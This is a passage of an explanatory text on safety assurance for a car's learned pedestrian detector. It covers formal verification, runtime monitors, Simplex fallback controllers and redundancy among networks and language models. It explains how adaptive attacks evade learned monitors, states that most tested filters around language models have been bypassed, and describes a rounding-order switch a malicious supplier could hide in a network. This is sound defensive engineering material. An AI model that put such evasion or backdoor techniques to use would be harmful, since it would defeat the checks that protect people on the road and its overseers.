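Even where the property is clear, a limit on the change per pixel describes real disturbances badly. Fog mixes the light from each object with the brightness of the fog itself. In a simple model, a pixel of brightness $x$ becomes

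$$x' = t\,x + (1 - t)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the brightness of the fog and $t$ the share of light that gets through. With $a = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$, a dark coat of brightness 0.1 becomes 0.34, a change of 61 brightness steps. A set that allowed every pixel to change by 61 steps independently would contain so many strange images that no useful proof could succeed.

*Semantic perturbation sets* solve this by varying the cause instead of the pixels. The verifier treats the fog formula as an extra first layer of the network, so the only uncertain input is $t$, between 0.7 and 1, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one. The proof covers accidents and attacks that follow the formula, but real fog gets thicker with distance, which the formula ignores because it uses a single $t$ for the whole image.

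Where no formula exists, researchers use a second network to generate the images. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition places such a generator in front of a classifier of handwritten digits, to cover digits that slant in various ways. Another set uses a generator that produces camera images of a vehicle at a given distance, and tests whether the network that receives these images estimates the distance correctly. This generator's five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The best tools found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples for the 21 tasks in this set. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that real images are among them.

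It is hard to prove that a classifier tolerates camera movement. In the MetaRoom tasks, the verifier checks whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in half a microsecond. The tasks describe the movement by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. This loses the connection between pixels, just as interval bounds lose the connection between $h_1$ and $h_2$.

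A proof that covers a sticker needs a different set of images, in which the pixels inside a patch can take any value and the others stay fixed. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels has 30,625 possible positions in an image of 224 × 224. Each position needs its own proof, and together these proofs cover only one photograph of one pedestrian. The bounds are also very loose, because the patch contains 7,500 colour values that can each range from black to full brightness.

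### The network in the car

A proof about a neural network may not hold for the program that runs on the car's chip, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the counterexamples tools submitted violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the organisers' machine, because the two rounded differently. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years.

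Accepting violations within a tolerance of one millionth created contradictions, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the slightly relaxed one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues settled on one software version for checking and required every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated input set. They concede that results in borderline cases still depend on how a particular machine calculates.

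Those differences are tiny, and a carmaker could guard against accidental ones by requiring a safety margin, for example $y > 0.01$ instead of $y > 0$, but someone who builds the network can make them large. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 100,000,001 gets rounded to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. A malicious supplier could hide such a sum in a network and use the result as a switch, so that the network behaves well when calculated in the verifier's order and badly when calculated in the car's. A valid proof about the network's mathematical description would then not rule out failures in the car.

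Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, keeps its bounds valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But a proof that allows for rounding in one order of operations does not necessarily hold for another, and the car's chip may use a different order. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point effects as a concern but leave them outside the scope of their white paper.

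Compression is a more ordinary problem. If engineers verify a network with 32-bit weights and then store the weights as 8-bit integers, the car contains a different network, and they have to verify the new one. The proof also assumes that the weights don't change afterwards, which a cryptographic fingerprint can confirm. One tool in the competition, NNV, can handle weights that are uncertain within a range. This might cover the small errors of an analog chip, but a flipped exponent bit would put a weight far outside any such range.

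Verification tools can have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one such answer. The organisers therefore include tasks with known answers, some with counterexamples hidden so that standard attacks rarely find them. A tool that claims to prove the property when a counterexample exists has a fault. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, because a small checker is easier to trust than a large verifier.

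### Proofs about the whole control loop

A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may still stop in time, which is what matters to people on the road. Some researchers therefore verify the *closed loop*, in which a controller acts on a vehicle, the vehicle moves, and the controller reacts to its new state. One property they prove is *forward invariance*, which means that a system starting in a certain set of safe states never leaves it.

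These proofs can cover every state in a stated range, not just those near some test examples. In one set of twelve tasks in 2026, the systems had two to six state variables, such as position or speed. Three tools settled all twelve tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Such a proof also requires a mathematical model of how the system moves. A task about a small drone with four rotors uses a neural network to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof doesn't cover gusts of wind that the approximation leaves out.

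A camera makes the loop much harder to close, because the model must predict what the camera will see. Researchers have closed the loop for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, again using a generator to produce the images. The generator takes two numbers for the aircraft's position and heading and two for everything else in the scene.

The alternative is to leave the camera out of the proof and state what the proof requires from it. Suppose the example car drives at 70 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian and brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the detector reports the person. The car needs about 24 metres to stop. If it starts 50 metres away, it can travel 26 metres before it must brake, which takes 1.36 seconds, enough for 13 images. It follows from simple physics that the car stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of those images.

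The proof holds whether the misses come from a flipped bit, a patch of glare or a malicious image, as long as at least one detection in 13 gets through. That depends on the detector, whose misses probably cluster in consecutive images. A printed pattern that works at every distance from 50 metres down to 24 would prevent all 13 detections.

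## Can a monitor catch failures during operation?

The braking proof requires the detector to find the pedestrian in at least one of 13 images, and nobody can guarantee this in advance. But engineers can use a *runtime monitor*, which checks the detector while the car drives and signals or intervenes when something looks wrong.

Monitors differ mainly in what they observe:

| What the monitor observes | What it checks in the example car |
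|---|---|
| Inputs | Does the image resemble the training data? |
| Internal activations | Does the network process the image in a usual way? |
| Outputs | Is the detector confident, and do its reports fit together over time? |
| Hardware | Do memory errors, temperature and power consumption look normal? |
| The car's physical state | Can the car still stop in time? |

### From the image to the chip

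The simplest input monitor checks whether the system is operating under its stated conditions. SMIRK's operational design domain requires clear daylight and a speed of at most 70 km/h, and a light sensor and the speedometer can confirm both. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates this check from *out-of-distribution detection*, which compares the input with the training data. A pedestrian in a carnival costume at noon is within the domain but may be unlike anyone in the training images.

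One way to make the comparison is to use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it on the detector's own training images until the reconstructions look right. Because it has only learned to compress familiar images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. The engineers then measure the reconstruction error on other familiar images and choose a threshold that, say, 99 per cent of the errors fall below. In the car, the autoencoder reconstructs every new image, and an error above the threshold raises an alarm.

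Activation monitors check the values inside a network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested one called Outside-the-Box. Engineers run the training images through the network and record, for each class, the lowest and highest value of every feature in the last layer before the answer. These ranges form a box for that class. If the network answers "pedestrian" while any feature lies outside the pedestrian box, the monitor raises an alarm. The range checks against bit flips are similar but don't use separate ranges for each class. Guérin and colleagues also found that engineers should leave out training images that the network gets wrong, because these stretch the boxes. Doing so raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent and barely affected false alarms.

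Another common method measures how far the features $e(x)$ of an image are from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class $c$:

$$s(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, so a deviation of 0.5 adds much more to the distance in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 than in one that usually varies by 1.

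The most common output monitor uses the network's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest one is too low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this the standard method for comparison, but warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a pedestrian detector may produce no candidate detection for an object it misses, which leaves the monitor no confidence value to check.

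A monitor can catch some failures by checking whether detections are consistent over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that follows each detected object from image to image. If a nearby pedestrian disappears from the detector's reports without having left the area, the monitor raises an alarm. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures. In the two it missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that case. The disappearance rule also can't help when the detector never found the pedestrian.

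*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses a chip's power consumption to detect altered inputs, whereas hardware monitors usually look for failing memory or overheating. Paul and Zuzak assume that an adversarial example activates a network in unusual ways, which changes how much power the chip draws. They record the power consumption of a small chip while it processes clean inputs. A statistical test then compares the recording for each new input with this baseline, and the monitor raises an alarm if such a difference would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. Among 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

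### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A carmaker wants an alarm when the detector is wrong, but out-of-distribution detection raises one when the input is unfamiliar. A network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this difference matters. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. They tested 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. In at least half the experiments with new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, changed in brightness or altered by adversarial attacks.

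A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs also rejects correct answers. In one example, a network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly and 80.4 per cent after a moderate change in brightness. If the brightened images count as unfamiliar, the detector rejects all of them, including the four in five that the network classified correctly. It is unclear whether they should count as unfamiliar, and Guérin and colleagues argue that nobody has an objective definition of the term. They recommend judging monitors by the network errors they catch.

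Li, Lu and colleagues show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many methods aren't reliable at recognising unfamiliar inputs either. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. *AUROC* is the probability that a random image that should raise an alarm gets a higher alarm score than a random image that shouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network hadn't been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped. The same could happen to a pedestrian detector trained only to distinguish people from traffic cones.

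*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) contains the most relevant test for the example car. It tested whether a monitor could identify the photographs in which YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed a person. On ordinary photographs, three out-of-distribution methods had AUROC values between 0.525 and 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though they had been adapted to YOLOv8 and fitted only to images in which it had found everyone.

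Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor directly on examples of missed people. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent. Its AUROC was 0.929. YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people in all the photographs, but 84.5 per cent of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted when its false-alarm rate was 5 per cent. Part of the monitor's advantage over the out-of-distribution methods comes from the labels, which those methods didn't have.

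The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including sketches and cartoons, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average. The paper's conclusion gives about 85 per cent for unfamiliar images as well, but its results table contradicts this. A monitor that learns from known failures therefore seems to work best on failures of the same kind.

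Other methods have not reliably beaten a classifier's own confidence at catching its errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the published methods it tested beat confidence across a realistic range of failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no method that beat it consistently on medical images, and concluded that success at out-of-distribution detection doesn't reliably predict success at catching errors. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), confidence was the best of the tested methods for recognising wrong answers, though not for recognising unfamiliar images. All three studies tested classifiers, which always give an answer, so the results don't carry over to a detector that reports nothing.

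There is some evidence that a monitor can catch errors by detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that every detector tested separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones much better than from misclassified ones. When a detector wrongly flags a familiar image as unfamiliar, the alarm is therefore sometimes a useful warning that the image has been misclassified.

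### False alarms by the hour

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them raises 1,080 false alarms an hour. At the example car's ten images a second, it would raise 360. Zimmermann and colleagues report their results at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would mean 5,400 false alarms an hour at 30 images a second. To raise only one an hour at that speed, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent.

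Engineers can make the monitor wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen with probability 0.01³, or about once in nine hours. At 70 km/h, the car travels only 1.3 metres during the two extra images. But successive images look alike, so false alarms probably cluster. If each cluster lasted a full second, there would be 36 clusters an hour, and waiting for three alarms in a row would remove none of them.

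A test with no false alarms may also be too small to rule out frequent ones. The consistency monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* raised none in 100 normal scenarios. By the formula for failure-free tests, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it raises a false alarm in fewer than 3 per cent of such scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that limit would allow nearly two false alarms an hour.

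A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change after release. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a robot monitor that adjusts its alarm threshold during use. In most tests, it raised false alarms in 8 to 9 per cent of successful attempts at a task, but this rose to 19 to 37 per cent when several conditions changed at once. In one test, the monitor adjusted its threshold after every attempt, including failed ones. False alarms fell to 0.5 per cent, but it flagged only 29 per cent of failures, apparently because it had learned to treat them as normal. When it learned from successes alone, it flagged 94 per cent.

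### A simple controller in reserve

The monitors described so far try to detect when a learned component is wrong. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha developed for control systems, doesn't need to. It combines a complex controller that performs well but can't be verified, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The switch checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the complex controller's action, regardless of how the complex controller chose that action.

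Suppose the car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, and the simple controller brakes with deceleration $a$. The car can still stop if $d \geq v^2/2a$. Before the switch leaves the complex controller in charge for another interval $\Delta t$, it checks whether the car would still be able to stop at the end of it:

$$d - v\,\Delta t \;\geq\; \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 70 km/h, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, the simple controller takes over when the obstacle is less than 25.6 metres away. The proof goes step by step. If the car can stop now, then either the condition holds and it will still be able to stop after the next interval, or the simple controller brakes immediately. (If the car might accelerate during the interval, the formula needs a larger margin.)

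This argument holds whether the complex controller is wrong because of a gap in the training data, a flipped bit or a backdoor, provided that the brakes work and the switch has the correct value of $d$.

### The guard has to see the obstacle

Knowing $d$ is the difficult part, because a car has to perceive the obstacle first, whereas in many control systems an instrument measures the state directly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes more generally that a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception may no longer be safe when it relies on a neural network for perception, for example when fog causes the network to misjudge the lane.

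*Perception Simplex* uses a guard that measures distances with lidar, a laser scanner, and groups the measured points into objects with a conventional geometric algorithm. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a team that includes Sha, summarise its guarantee. The guard is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq kx + b,$$

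where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the algorithm. Take the invented values $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres. An obstacle 30 centimetres high, such as a person lying in the road, is then certain to be detected only within 10 metres. Braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop in that distance from about 45 km/h, so that would be its highest safe speed.

The guard detects obstacles without identifying them, so nobody has to specify what a pedestrian is. But it also brakes for things that pose no danger. It treats everything in its field of view as being in the car's way, and its only response is a full stop.

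Synergistic Simplex reduces the unnecessary braking by letting the guard and the learned system exchange information. The guard can send an obstacle's position to the learned planner and request a new plan, which must pass the same safety check before the guard accepts it. The guard can also use the learned lane detector to judge whether an obstacle is in the car's lane. If the obstacle is in the neighbouring lane, the car releases the accelerator instead of braking.

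Safety engineers normally forbid a guard to rely on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues therefore model how faults spread. Each component is a node in a graph, and a fault passes along each connection with a certain probability. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane-detection fault causes the planner to fail, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane-detection fault disables the guard. The planner then fails with these probabilities:

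| What is faulty | No guard | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | $f_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Both | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ |

The new connection does not reduce safety when only obstacle detection is faulty, but it does when both are faulty. With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the planner fails with probability 0.92 without a guard, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept this because the guarantee never covered two simultaneous faults. But they forbid the guard from using anything that the learned obstacle detector depends on, since one fault could then disable both.

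They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each setting. In each run, they made the learned system drive as if an obstacle weren't there. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car crashed every time, and the cars guarded by Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex never crashed. When the obstacle was beside the lane, Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes because it kept stopping, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven. In a separate test in another simulator, the learned planner could try again after a warning from the guard, and it completed 29 of 39 routes.

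The independence of the two learned functions is doubtful in this experiment because a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data. Bansal and colleagues call the functions independent because neither uses the other's output, but glare or poisoned training data could corrupt both at once, leading to the outcome in the last row of the table.

The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. For the example car's main task, it therefore covers a pedestrian standing or lying in the road but not one stepping off the kerb. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

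### Attackers who know the monitor

A pattern printed on a jacket doesn't change the wearer's height or position, so it has no effect on a lidar guard. An attacker would have to interfere with the lidar, and the assumption of working sensors excludes that case. Learned monitors, and monitors that depend on the detector's features, are easier to defeat.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them. Ordinary attacks only search for an image that the model gets wrong, but Carlini and Wagner searched for one that the detector would also accept. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) improved this kind of search and reduced the detection rate of four newer methods to zero.

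Tramèr (2022) gives a theoretical reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image, and suppose that for every change up to size $\varepsilon$, either the detector rejects the altered image or the model answers correctly. Anyone could then build a classifier that is right for every change up to $\varepsilon/2$:

1. Take the image $z$, which someone may have altered.
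2. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the model's answer for that image.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the clean original is one and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$. Any input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original. The detector would have rejected that input if the model's answer were wrong, so the answer is right.

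The search would take far too long to be practical, but the argument helps check published claims. If a model and its detector together withstood all changes up to 16/255 on 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 would have to exist. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested reached 61.6 per cent against a single attack. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 11 of 13 detectors implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. Their developers most likely tested them against weak attacks.

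This is a reason for caution about the power monitor. It caught 99.984 per cent of adversarial examples, but those came from three standard attack algorithms, which try to fool a model without regard to its power consumption. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that translates a network's internal features into concepts such as "wheels" or "ears", and that recognised both ordinary errors and adversarial examples with about 80 per cent accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that an attack designed to fool both the detector and DINO could evade their monitor. The prime-number detector of Kaul and colleagues still worked fairly well against adaptive attackers who didn't know its secret bits.

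An attack can evade a monitor without being designed to. Attacks on object detectors usually make detections disappear, so some monitors check for a drop in the number of detections. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, ran a standard attack on four detectors built from *spiking* networks, which communicate in pulses. One of them, EMS-YOLO, kept 71 per cent of its detections while its accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042. Nearly all the remaining detections were wrong, and a monitor that only counted them would have picked up little sign of the failure. This is a single case, since the other three detectors lost most of their detections, as did EMS-YOLO under a stronger attack.

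Filters around language models have the same weakness, and adaptive attackers have got past most of those that researchers tested this way.

Attackers can also trigger alarms on purpose. If an unusual image is enough to make the car stop, someone can stop every passing car by putting up a strange poster. This is an attack on availability, and it succeeds even though the monitor works as designed.

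### After the alarm

An alarm rarely shows whether an accident or an attack caused it, so the response has to be safe in both cases. Mohseni and colleagues describe the general approach as *selective prediction*, in which the model gives a prediction only when its confidence is high, and otherwise a fail-safe plan takes over. The model can handle fewer situations the more often it withholds a prediction.

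The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If it only releases the accelerator, passengers may barely notice a few false alarms an hour. Slowing to 35 km/h also cuts the car's stopping distance from 24 metres to 6. If every alarm causes an emergency stop, even one false alarm a month may be too many. A sensible design therefore starts with a mild response and brakes hard only when other evidence, such as a radar echo straight ahead, confirms the danger.

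Handing control to the driver works for problems that develop slowly, such as thickening fog, but it is too slow when the system misses a pedestrian. A driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and react covers 58 metres at 70 km/h, while the example car has only 26 metres left before it must brake.

Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that stops without warning on a fast road may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than before. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so if a runway detector raises an alarm during landing, the pilot has to land by other means or climb away and try again. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution and calls for a correction that interferes as little as possible, though it says interference is hard to measure.

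The fallback also needs correct information about the situation. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US safety regulator (2023), the taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi carried out its planned response, pulling over to clear the traffic lane, and dragged her along. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a similar crash.

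## Does redundancy work for learned components?

Engineers often protect a system against a failing component by installing several and comparing their outputs. Suppose a car runs the same pedestrian detector on three computers and follows the majority. If each computer develops a random fault in a given hour with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least two are faulty with probability

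$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

For $p = 10^{-3}$, that is about three in a million, roughly 330 times lower than for one computer. But the three detectors have the same weights, so if one misses a skateboarder, all three do, and the vote is unanimous. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise note that copying a conventional program also copies its design faults.

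Identical copies can still help a little if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers in which running two copies of the same software slightly out of step was enough to tolerate 82 per cent of the failures caused by software. In another experiment, researchers gave a failed program a slightly altered input. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Neural networks seem to vary in the same way. Crawford and colleagues found that small crops and rotations undo some attacks but not others.

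### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The method assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

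Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs, a figure derived from the published test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The two universities were thousands of miles apart, but the distance had no obvious effect on whether their programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

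About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Experience didn't reliably prevent shared faults either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

A long dispute followed. Algirdas Avižienis, who later led the work on the 2004 definitions, was the main advocate of N-version programming. He and some of his former students objected that the experiment was small and that its student programmers had followed no strict development process. They reported that similar faults were rare in their own experiment, which used six programs written in six languages.

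In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The six-language experiment had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided, and its 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. The results of a NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in that experiment. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic" in a 2005 paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

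Redundancy improved average reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Single programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.004 per cent, a rate about 17 times lower. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A carmaker has to assess one particular system, and a good average over many possible systems isn't enough to show that this one is reliable.

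### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if nobody copied anything. They imagine a population of all the programs that developers might write for a task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$. If developers produce two versions independently, both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs $X$ that the system meets in use, this gives

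$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

Independence would give the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally hard.

Suppose $\theta = 0.5$ on 2 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 per cent, whereas if their failures were independent the figure would be 0.01 per cent. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 to 50 per cent.

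An attacker doesn't have to wait for hard inputs to occur:

| | Inputs from normal use | Inputs chosen from the hard 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1% | 50% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.5% | 25% |
| At least two of three fail | 1% | 50% |

The 25 per cent is an average over many possible pairs of versions. Against one particular pair, the attacker would need about four attempts to find a hard input on which both fail, and could then use that input every time.

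In this example, a majority vote among three versions doesn't help, and it would increase the failure rate if $\theta$ were above 0.5 on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding versions can have this effect because the majority is then more likely to be wrong than any single version. Two detectors do better if the car brakes whenever either of them reports a pedestrian, because it then misses only the people whom both miss. But this also causes more ghost braking, because a false detection by either one is enough to stop the car.

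The gap can be large for very reliable systems. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five versions would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when difficulty is assumed to vary across inputs as it does in the example.

The model fits neural networks naturally. The population is all the networks that a training recipe could produce with different random starting weights, and $\theta(x)$ is the share of them that get image $x$ wrong. Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could estimate $\theta$ for a new program, because that would require many independently written versions. A developer who can train a hundred small networks overnight has a better chance of estimating it.

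### Forcing the versions apart

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers produce by different methods, $A$ and $B$. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard for $A$ tend to be easy for $B$, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

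Suppose method $A$ produces camera detectors that fail half the time on the 2 per cent of encounters that happen at dusk. Method $B$ produces radar detectors that fail half the time on the 2 per cent where a pedestrian stands next to a metal fence. If no pedestrian ever stands by a fence at dusk, the two detectors never fail together. But if more than 2 per cent of the dusk encounters also involve a fence, they fail together more often than independent detectors with the same failure rates would.

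Nobody can assume that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. The second method also has to be good enough on its own, because adding a very different but much worse detector can give the car more joint failures than using two detectors built by the better method. For majority votes among three detectors, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods.

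Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch such mistakes. Separate teams can't correct a mistake in requirements that they all receive. Similarly, if the labelling instructions leave out people lying in the road, every detector trained on those labels may miss them.

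### Do language models share mistakes?

The largest body of evidence on separately developed learned components comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

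These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Some of the agreement presumably comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the proportion of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. This is closer to what a system designer needs.

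*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right on more than 99 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 tested models gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

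Agreement between confident models isn't strong evidence that an answer is correct either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant in at least one comparison.

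Cheap code from language models has also revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Ten programs from one language model are probably more like ten samples from one method than the work of ten teams, so Eckhardt and Lee's variance term should apply in full.

### Which differences help?

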